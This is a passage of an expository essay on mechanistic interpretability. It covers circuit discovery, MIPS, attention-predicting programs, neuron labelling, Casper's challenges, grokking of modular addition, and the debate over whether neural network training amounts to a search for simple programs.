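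An experiment inside the network can distinguish the two programs. With the inputs 7 and 2, h₁ is 5. With the inputs 3 and 4, h₁ is 0 and the output is 4. We can then run the network on 3 and 4 again, but replace h₁ with the 5 from the first run. If h₁ holds the excess of x over y, the output should be 4 + 5 = 9. If h₁ records that x is larger, the network should return x, which is 3. The output is 9, so the second program matches the network's outputs but doesn't describe how the network computes them. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Causal scrubbing, the testing method that Casper found most promising, also replaces internal values to check a proposed explanation.

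The values of the neurons also form a trace of the computation, which a black box would not provide. Joshi and colleagues proved that traces can turn an intractable learning problem into an easy one, but in their theorems the learner can read each entry. In a parity trace, an entry might record that the count so far is odd. In a large network, the same fact might appear as a slight shift in the values of hundreds of neurons, so researchers first have to work out how the network represents it.

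The weights provide a complete and exact program, which program induction never has. A Python file that listed every weight and did the arithmetic would behave just like the network. But for a model with three billion weights, the file would contain three billion constants and be no easier to understand than the weights themselves. The hard part is finding an equivalent program that people can understand. This resembles superoptimization, except that the goal is clarity rather than speed.

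### The complexity of finding a circuit

Many researchers begin by looking for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for some behaviour, so that they have fewer neurons to explain. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard this search is in multi-layer perceptrons, which consist of successive layers of neurons and form part of every standard language model.

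In one of their problems, the searcher has a network M, one input x and a number u, and must find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, C(x) = M(x), or report that none exists. Without the size limit, the whole network would be a trivial answer. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ candidate circuits of ten neurons, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 8 million years to test them all.

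That problem is local, because the circuit has to match the network only on known inputs. A global circuit has to match it on all of them:

∃C ∀x C(x) = M(x)

This has the same form as synthesis from a complete specification, with a circuit in place of a program.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such problems are NP-hard, and that some are hard for a class that is probably harder than NP. An algorithm could still be practical if its running time grew very quickly only with some feature that stays small, such as the number of layers. But they showed that limiting such features doesn't help for many of the problems, so finding a circuit can be hard even in a shallow network. Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one, or a method that is only usually right, doesn't help in many cases either.

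Some more modest goals are easy to achieve. For example, an algorithm can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit still produces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it needs, although it may contain many useless ones. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal and give efficient algorithms for finding them. They also show how to convert some of the hard problems into standard ones that have good heuristics.

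Like the theorems on program synthesis, these results are about the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues argue that experiments also suggest the problem is hard, since existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't behave like the network. But those failures could also reflect poor methods. SAT solvers handle many large instances of NP-hard problems, and nobody has proved that trained networks are among the difficult cases. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is one attempt to automate the search for circuits with provable guarantees.

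Even a circuit that performs a task correctly in isolation may play a different role in the full network. Casper cited an experiment in which researchers made a network of random weights perform a task just by deleting the weights that hurt its performance. Nobody would say that the original random network had contained a mechanism for that task.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises two further problems. Different search methods can produce distinct circuits for the same behaviour. In general, methods that scale to language models cannot discover an algorithm that the researchers did not specify beforehand, the difficulty Casper had described.

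### MIPS and small recurrent networks

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPS, a system that automates the whole process for very small networks. MIPS uses gradient descent to train an ordinary network on a task, then converts the network into Python. Earlier differentiable interpreters used gradient descent to choose a program's instructions directly, with poor results.

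The networks are recurrent, meaning they process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. One function computes the next hidden state from the old one and the new item, and another computes an output from the hidden state. MIPS works in four stages.

First, it looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on the test data, because a small network should be easier to read. Its settings allow about 75 million network shapes.

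Next, MIPS converts the weights to a simpler version that leaves the network's behavior unchanged, then rounds those within 0.01 of a whole number. For example, a network that stores twice a number and later halves it behaves exactly like one that stores the number itself, and which version training produces is more or less random. For a task that adds the last five items of a list, the program MIPS produced without this stage contained constants such as 198, 472 and 483. With it, the program stored the last five items and added them.

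The third stage is to work out what the hidden state represents. When Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states of a network that adds binary numbers, the points fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the output bit and the carry. When the hidden state represents whole numbers, the points form a regular grid. For example, if one coordinate takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5. Each value is 1.5 times a whole number, plus 0.2, so MIPS can replace the values with the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

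The network is now a table that gives the next state for every state and input. In the last stage, MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce this table. For binary addition, it found these two, where b is the carry and c and d are the next digits of the two numbers:

`next_a = b ^ c ^ d`

`next_b = b + c + d > 1`

The first line gives the next digit of the sum, which is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. The second gives the new carry. People learn this method at school. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length. Each step adds three bits, a task on which Gaunt and colleagues' gradient-based search for circuits had almost always failed.

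MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, solved 30. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could solve tasks that a language model missed, and it solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is weak evidence of which method is better, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts and saw two lists of ten items, while MIPS trained each network for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 sequences. The researchers also left out every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

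MIPS could not recover a program for the largest number seen so far, or for addition in any base from 3 to 7. In some cases, noise in the network caused a few wrong entries in the table, and the search for an exact formula failed even though a person could still see the pattern. In others, the network did not use discrete states. For example, the network that decided whether 0 or 1 was more common in a list kept a running value on a continuous scale.

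The third stage also scales poorly. To find which pattern of bits each cluster stands for, MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

| Bits in the hidden state | Clusters | Possible assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 32 | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |

This may be why MIPS recovered the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four. MIPS still searches for a network, an assignment and a formula, although Michaud and colleagues call it search-free because the learning happens during training. It answers part of Casper's objection, since no person has to guess the program, but it works by making the network and the program small enough to search.

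### Programs that predict attention

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* takes the opposite approach. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to explain one kind of component, the attention head, in existing language models with up to about three billion parameters. Most language models are transformers, whose layers each contain several heads that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. One head might put nearly all its weight on the previous token, while another might connect verbs with their subjects.

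Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories. They gave a summary of the largest weights to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that predicts the head's weights from the text alone. The function could use standard language-processing tools, such as software that identifies the grammatical role of each word. They ran the function, showed the model where its predictions were best and worst, and asked for one revision. This resembles CEGIS, but uses a score instead of a strict test.

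The score measures the overlap between the real and predicted weights. It is calculated by adding up the smaller of the two weights for every pair of tokens and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. For example, a head might give 0.7 to the previous token, 0.2 to the first token and 0.1 to the current one, while the program puts all its weight on the previous token. The smaller weights then add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%.

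Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in the four models cost about $150, or 9 cents a head, so the number of heads is no great obstacle to this method. The programs fit three of the models fairly well. Hayes and colleagues report an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although their appendix gives lower figures for the first two, 61% and 67%. BERT, which can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, was much harder to fit.

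These averages come from choosing the best program for each head from all the programs written for that model. The program written for a head was almost never the best one for it. In TinyLlama, another head's program fitted better in 99.9% of cases, and the average overlap was 28% when each head had to use its own. The language model was therefore poor at identifying what individual heads do, but it produced a useful library of patterns. Many of the best programs are very simple, and a large share of GPT-2's heads mostly give weight to the first token.

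A program may predict a head's attention weights well and still miss what affects the model's output, so Hayes and colleagues replaced the real attention weights with the programs, starting with the best-fitting heads. They then measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, as in a rise from 10 to 11.6. Accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions did not fall significantly until programs had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

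However, a model may simply not need those heads. Hayes and colleagues checked this by deleting the same heads outright:

| Model | Effect on perplexity | Effect on question answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Deletion worse at every level tested | Nearly the same until about half the heads are gone |
| TinyLlama | Nearly the same up to about a quarter of the heads | Nearly the same until about a third are gone |
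| Llama-3B | Deletion worse at every level tested | Programs better than deletion |

The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are good evidence that the programs preserve something useful. Deleting the heads did just as well on question answering for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, over most or all of the range in which the programs did no harm, so those results are not good evidence of this. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30–40% of heads, which is too strong a claim for GPT-2 and TinyLlama. They suggest that the first heads replaced are mostly ones that put their attention weight on the first token and contribute little.

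Replacing a head with the wrong kind of program did far more harm than deleting it. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. The models therefore depend on where many of these heads place their attention weight, though perhaps only because some heads would do damage by placing it elsewhere.

Much of each model remains unexplained even where the programs fit perfectly. A program predicts how much attention a head gives to each token, but not what information the head then copies from it. The original weights still determine that. The layers between the attention heads, where much of the computation takes place, are also unchanged. In GPT-2, the weights that determine attention patterns make up only about a sixth of the weights in each layer.

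The programs also take the text as input, while a real head takes the results of earlier layers. A program that uses a grammar tool to find a verb's subject doesn't explain how the network finds it. The program describes the head's behaviour, much as program induction describes a black box, although here the black box is one small component that researchers can replace and test separately.

### The meaning of individual neurons

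If researchers knew what every neuron represented, they would have something like a program with meaningful variable names. Many had given up on this because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that networks use overlapping patterns to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the patterns into more readable units.

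Recent work suggests that researchers may have given up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computation about as sparsely as the units from sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons directly to trace circuits.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons have one main meaning. In Cammarata's account, the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects pointed shapes, since it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. With current AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have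 one main meaning.

For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata put the figure at roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. In November, researchers at Anthropic separately reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

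Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still mix concepts, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The cat-and-car neuron illustrates the risk of a loose definition. Almost any set of objects has something in common, so a person or a language model can usually find a description that covers them. A better test is whether the description predicts the neuron's response to new images. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the figures for Qwen3-32B preliminary.

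Even accurate labels for every neuron would leave most of the program unknown. Similarly, you can know that one variable in a piece of software holds a price and another holds a date without knowing what the software does with them. What a neuron contributes can depend on many others, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in something dangerous when it fires with another harmless-looking neuron.

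Labels could still make the search for a program easier, as readable names for routines did in LILO, and they are already easy to produce. With *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. But researchers can't run a verbal description in place of the neuron, as Hayes and colleagues did with their programs, so its errors are harder to detect.

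Casper's concerns about method have become fairly mainstream. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) says that the field's methods need both conceptual and practical improvements, and its many co-authors include Casper, Nanda and researchers from Anthropic.

### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by building a network whose program they already know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do.

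Suppose a network must compute, at each letter of a word, what share of the letters so far are "a". An attention head can do this by giving equal weight to every letter up to the current one and averaging a value that is 1 for "a" and 0 for anything else. At the fourth letter of "banana", it averages 0, 1, 0 and 1 and gets 0.5. In RASP, a programmer would write one operation to select those letters and another to average their values. The compiler works out network weights that carry out both operations.

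Researchers can test an interpretability method by applying it to the weights of a compiled network and checking whether it recovers the original program. But a method that passes might still fail on a trained network, because nothing in training requires information to be stored as neatly as a compiler stores it. Even in tiny networks, MIPS needed a whole stage to tidy up how information was stored.

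Also in 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen developed Transformer Programs. They restricted a transformer so that each part corresponds to a simple discrete rule, trained it on data and then converted it into a readable program. Unlike Tracr, this method doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm beforehand.

Hayes and colleagues point out that both approaches are precise but require a special architecture or training from scratch, so neither can explain an existing language model. The restrictions also limit what the network can learn easily, much as a small domain-specific language limits a synthesizer. Casper nevertheless saw designing networks for readability as a neglected option that could make it easier to translate them into programs automatically.

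### Two networks with secret programs

A weakness of much interpretability research is that researchers choose tasks they expect to be able to explain. To avoid this, Casper set two challenges in February 2023. In each, the task was to recover a secret program by studying a small network that Casper had trained on the program's labels. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both by the end of May, as Casper reported in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

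The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. The secret program compared each image with one reference image, and put very similar or very different images in one group and the rest in the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors for the reference image and for its opposite, and that it put an image in the first group if either kind of detector responded. They confirmed this with causal scrubbing. Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. However, he had published the reference image as a hint, and another person used it to find the program by trying inputs, without looking inside the network.

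The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, x and y, and answered 0 or 1. The program that produced its labels keeps a running score z, which starts at 0:

1. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5 and add the result to z.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and z is below −3, add 5.5.
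5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

There are only about 13,000 possible input pairs. The network trained on half of them and classified 97% of the rest correctly, but it did not contain this program. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that almost all the computation happened in the embeddings, the lists of numbers the network stores for each possible input. The later layers added a simple function, and the attention heads did very little. The network seemed to label each new pair by interpolating from similar pairs it had seen in training. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that recovering the original program from such a network would not be feasible, and Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk".

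Both results surprised Casper, who had expected the challenges to last longer. They show that skilled people can explain small networks that they did not choose themselves. The second also shows that the comparison with program synthesis assumes the network contains a short program. A synthesizer fails if the program it needs is too long to find, but a network can do well on its task without containing a short one. An accurate explanation of such a network might be little more than a description of the stored numbers and how the network blends them.

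Casper took the second network as a warning against assuming that neural networks are "doing program induction" internally. But it is only one small network, and its task, an arbitrary mixture of square roots and remainders, offered little reward for learning the exact rule. Researchers have found a definite algorithm in the weights of other networks, such as a well-studied one that learned modular addition.

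## Whether training a network is a search for programs

Zach Furman argued in a January 2026 essay that deep learning works by finding simple programs. If he is right, the network that learned modular addition is typical and Casper's second network is unusual.

### What counts as a program

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. A logic gate takes two or three bits, and a Turing machine reads one symbol at a time. Without this limit, a single piece could take the whole input and look up the answer in a table, so every function would count as a program.

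Furman's claim is about what training adds, since any network, trained or not, is trivially a program that a computer can run. Some computer chips consist of a general grid of components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Furman compares a network's architecture to the grid and its trained weights to the configuration.

Programs compute functions, so anyone who searches for a program is also searching for a function. Furman makes the much less obvious claim that fitting a function by gradient descent resembles Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that favours short programs. For this to be true, training must be able to reach almost any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, and it must prefer simple solutions. Fitting a polynomial to data doesn't meet the first condition, because the result is always a polynomial.

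Furman says that many researchers at leading AI companies already believe some version of this idea, but few have written down the whole case.

### A network that adds by rotating

The best evidence comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 30 is 17 because the count restarts at 113. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

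The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle, which it can combine with identities from school trigonometry:

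cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is approximately

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each αₖ is a fixed weight. Each k is a frequency, the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ and partly cancel. The table shows some scores for 100 + 30 with every αₖ set to 1.

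| Possible answer | Score with k = 14 only | Score with all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

With one frequency, 25 scores almost as highly as the correct answer. The other four separate them clearly.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula's values, the network's error on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies inside the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These interventions make it very unlikely that the formula merely imitates the network's behaviour.

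The researchers tested the network at many points in training, with and without the five frequencies, and found that the trigonometric algorithm formed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

The network lost its memorised answers because of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they are needed to fit the training data. Without such a penalty, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes an explanation by Varma and colleagues that weight decay favours the algorithm or the memorised answers, depending on which can fit the data with smaller weights. From this they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorising.

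### How far the example reaches

The training data contained sums but no hints about how to calculate them, yet gradient descent produced a compact method. Other architectures have learned similar methods. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same trigonometric method in a recurrent network, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports its main ingredients in an image generator that had to draw the answer.

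However, all these networks learned the same task, which has a short, exact rule. There is no such rule for predicting the next word of a newspaper article. The original network was also very small and trained under a heavy penalty on its weights. Casper's second network was small too, but it learned to interpolate between stored examples, so the two opposite results cannot establish what large networks usually do.

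Furman accepts that such clean results are rare and adds a more realistic example, the image classifier InceptionV1. Its car detector combines signals from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and those detectors combine simpler shapes. The network reuses its edge detectors to recognize faces, buildings and many other things, as a programmer reuses a routine. This is good evidence of composition in a network trained on real photographs, though researchers have explained only parts of InceptionV1 in this way.

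Most networks look much messier. Furman replies that a working program can look messy to someone who studies it at the wrong level. Two researchers applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that runs Atari games, for example by disabling single transistors to see which games stopped working. The chip was running programs, but they learned little about how it works.

This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If readable circuits count in its favour and unreadable ones don't count against it, no result from interpretability could refute it. Furman would need to predict something about unreadable networks that might turn out to be false.

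### Which program did the network learn?

Researchers have disagreed about which program a network learns even for modular addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two designs, known as the clock and the pizza, that both represent the input numbers as points on a circle. A clock network adds the points' angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. A pizza network adds the points as vectors, which requires no multiplication, and later layers compute the answer. One network can contain both designs.

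McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. For instance, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split exactly this way, but groups of neurons, each with its own frequency, can still narrow down the answer approximately. The researchers found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers.

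Similarly, two programmers may implement the same sorting algorithm with different instructions. Whether the networks learned one program or several depends on how detailed the description is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a network need not carry out the trigonometric formula literally, so researchers look for internal variables that behave like the formula's components.

A program that used only one frequency would be shorter, and it would always choose the right answer if the arithmetic were exact. But McCracken and colleagues found that networks rarely learn it. The number of frequencies usually grows with the logarithm of the modulus, but the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, use every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113). Other theorists had proved that using every frequency gives the largest possible margin between the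 score of the right answer and those of the wrong ones.

Training therefore seems to favour a wide margin over the shortest program, at least on this task. It may still favour simple solutions in general, since this one is far more compact than a table of 12,769 answers, but the result suggests that program length is the wrong measure of simplicity.

### Indirect evidence and other explanations

Furman also argues from facts that theories of learning struggle to explain. Approximating an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε takes at least about

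ε^(−d/r)

parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. If r is 2 and ε is 0.1, a function of 20 inputs needs about 10¹⁰ parameters, and a function of the million pixels in a photograph needs about 10^500,000. Networks manage with millions or billions, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary.

Furman thinks they are special because they can be built from simple steps. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* cites a supporting fact, that a network of size proportional to T² can represent any true-or-false function that a program computes in T steps. So if an efficient program computes such a function, a network of manageable size can represent it. But this doesn't rule out other kinds of special structure or guarantee that training will find the network.

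Another puzzle is that the same image classifier can learn real labels and generalize, or memorize randomly assigned labels. Furman's explanation is that a simple program exists for the real labels but not for the random ones. Networks with different designs also tend to develop similar internal representations, which might happen if they were converging on a small set of good programs.

Other explanations of generalization don't involve programs. Some theorists think that gradient descent tends to settle in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. Others describe very wide networks as fitting a nearly fixed set of features, much as classical statistical methods do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers can produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, which makes grokking look less like a general sign that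 a network has discovered a program.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains how trigonometric features could arise from the equations of gradient descent alone. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to add numbers encoded as a mixture of three waves, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the waves one at a time, from strongest to weakest. This account covers one type of small network, and Furman could accept it as a description of how the search proceeds. But it predicts the order of learning without assuming anything about programs, and the program hypothesis doesn't yet predict that order.

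### Two gaps in the hypothesis

Programs are discrete, while a network's weights can change by any amount. Suppose a network's output is f(x) + s × g(x), where g is an extra routine and s is a weight. The network uses the routine when s is 1 but not when s is 0. As s falls smoothly from 1 to 0, there is no obvious point at which one program becomes the other. The same problem arises in a real network during grokking, when the network contains both the memorised answers and the growing algorithm for thousands of training steps.

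Comparing outputs can't distinguish a table of all 12,769 answers from the trigonometric algorithm, because both compute the same function. A definition of "the program in the network" must therefore depend on the weights as well as the outputs. Furman says no satisfactory definition exists yet and calls this the representation problem.

Explicit search methods such as Levin search take exponentially longer as programs get longer. Gradient descent only follows the local slope of the error, which contains no term for program length. Furman therefore also has to explain why gradient descent would prefer simple programs at all, and why it finds good ones in a reasonable time.

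Furman tentatively suggests that networks place related programs near each other. If simple programs lie on the way to more complicated ones that contain them, gradient descent can build a program step by step without enumerating the alternatives. This would explain why gradient descent fails on long random parities, which have no useful intermediate steps. But this is still a conjecture, and nobody has shown that the programs people care about are arranged this way.

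### Programs as places in a landscape

Furman hopes that singular learning theory will offer a solution. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to study models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The basic idea is to measure how much the weights can change around a given setting while the model still performs almost as well.

A model might have two weights, u and v, that each range from −1 to 1. If its error is u² + v², the error is small only when both weights are close to 0. The settings with an error below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the error is just u², v has no effect, and these settings form a strip with an area of 0.04, more than 100 times as large. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the area of the disc shrinks in proportion to ε and that of the strip in proportion to ε^(1/2). The exponent, called the learning coefficient λ, is smaller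 when fewer weights matter.

This coefficient controls which solutions a Bayesian learner favours. Such a learner considers all possible weights, rather than following a slope, and gives more probability to those that fit the data well. With n examples, the region around a perfect solution gets probability roughly in proportion to n^(−λ), where λ is the coefficient. With 1,000 examples, a solution with a coefficient of 3 is therefore favoured over one with a coefficient of 5 by a factor of about 1,000², or a million. The learner favours simpler solutions even though the error has no term for simplicity.

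Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, applied this theory to programs. They replaced each entry in a Turing machine's instruction table with a set of probabilities, so that the machine draws a random instruction whenever it consults the table. Ordinary programs then become points in a continuous space, much as in TerpreT. Clift and colleagues proved that

λ ≤ ½(M + N) × C

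where M and N are the numbers of states and symbols available, and C is the smallest product of states and symbols that any correct program uses. If a task has a short program, λ must be small.

One of their two test tasks was to decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The table had two states and three symbols, which gave 30 adjustable numbers. If all 30 had mattered independently, λ would have been 15. The estimates of λ ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the settings. The researchers called them rough, but all were well below 15.

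The theory also suggests why a search can get stuck. A wrong program may have so much room around it that a Bayesian learner prefers it until there are enough examples. Suppose the wrong program has an average error of 0.01 and a coefficient of 3, while the correct program has a coefficient of 5. With n examples, the learner prefers the wrong program if 0.01n + 3 ln n is smaller than 5 ln n, which is true at 1,000 examples but not at 2,000. Clift and colleagues call such traps siren minima and suggest that they may help to explain the failures of TerpreT's gradient descent. They did not test this, and they note that nobody had proved continuous methods effective for large programs.

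In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) looked more closely at how a program's inner workings affect the landscape. They studied what happens when one machine for finding an A misreads an instruction, running it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible kinds of misreading, 24 never changed the answer when they occurred alone. The effects of the other six overlapped, so to a second-order approximation only four independent directions in the space made a difference. One of the four involved an obviously essential instruction, which keeps the machine in its "accept" state once it has found an A.

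Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different surroundings and different learning coefficients, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one because of how it computes that function. This partly answers the representation problem, because there need not be a sharp border between programs if each has its own characteristic geometry.

Murfet and Troiani present the extension to neural networks only as a hypothesis, and several steps are missing. The geometry depends on which universal machine runs the programs, and they doubt that there is a single natural choice. A machine with a built-in shortcut for part of a task would hide the structure of that part. The preference for small coefficients is also a result about Bayesian learners with a great deal of data, while networks learn by gradient descent. A large region is easier to find by chance, but that doesn't explain how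 gradient descent would reach it.

### A network built to learn anything learnable

A theorem by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon appears to solve the search problem completely. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, they proved that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, gradient descent can train a network of polynomial size to learn that class almost as accurately. Their result on learning parities from specially designed starting weights is one case of this theorem.

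This works because Abbe and Sandon design the starting weights so that training by gradient descent makes the network carry out the other learning algorithm step by step. To learn parities, for instance, they could set up the weights to perform Gaussian elimination. Each example would then change a few weights, much as a program changes entries in a computer's memory.

Engineers start ordinary networks from random weights, which contain no such algorithm. The proof also requires updates based on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon proved that with large batches and a little noise, gradient descent fails on parities and similar functions, whatever the starting weights. They also note that there may be no practical reason to replace a good learning algorithm with a network that imitates it. Their positive result refutes the claim that gradient descent is too weak in principle to find programs,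 but it doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds on photographs and text.

### Koppel's objections

Koppel, the synthesis researcher who disputed Furman's terminology, at first saw little in the essay beyond the observation that programs are elaborate curves. That idea was already familiar to Koppel, whose doctoral adviser used to say that machine learning was program synthesis under another name. Furman replied that Koppel had mistaken the essay's stronger claim for the trivial one.

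Koppel also challenged Furman's contrast between deep learning and methods in which a person builds assumptions into the representation, and asked for a single synthesis paper that doesn't build in such assumptions. This is a good challenge, since almost every successful synthesizer depends on a well-chosen language. Furman answered that the intended contrast was with the common view of networks as black boxes whose weights mean nothing in particular.

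Koppel reread the essay with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis" and was surprised that anyone would disagree. Koppel asked, rhetorically, whether networks would instead find the largest program before the smaller ones. Furman wished the point were obvious, but said many academics still describe language models as shallow pattern-matchers.

By the end, they disagreed more about whether the idea was new than about networks. Koppel predicted, more specifically, that networks should be about as modular as living things or evolved programs, with recognisable parts but many strange dependencies between them, and that their solutions should be fairly simple but not the simplest. The results on modular addition fit this prediction well, since the networks use more frequencies than they need. The prediction is weaker than the claim that training closely resembles Solomonoff induction.

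### What this would mean for extracting programs

If Furman is right, researchers who try to turn networks into programs are at least looking for something that exists. Reusable parts would help them most, because nearly all successful searches for large programs found the parts separately.

But Furman's definition limits only the size of each piece, not the number of pieces, so a circuit with a trillion logic gates counts as a program. A preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee a short program either, because the simplest program that fits the data may be enormous. Suppose a language model has learned 100 million unrelated facts, each taking 20 bits to record. Any program that reproduces them needs at least two billion bits, or 250 megabytes.

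Nothing in training rewards programs that people can read, either. Singular learning theory predicts that training favors solutions that leave many weights free to vary, but these may be no easier for people to follow. Furman suggests that networks may use an "instruction set" that is alien to us. Researchers would then have to work out that instruction set before translating the program, and the hypothesis offers no method for doing so. Researchers understood the addition network because its algorithm used trigonometry that mathematicians already knew.
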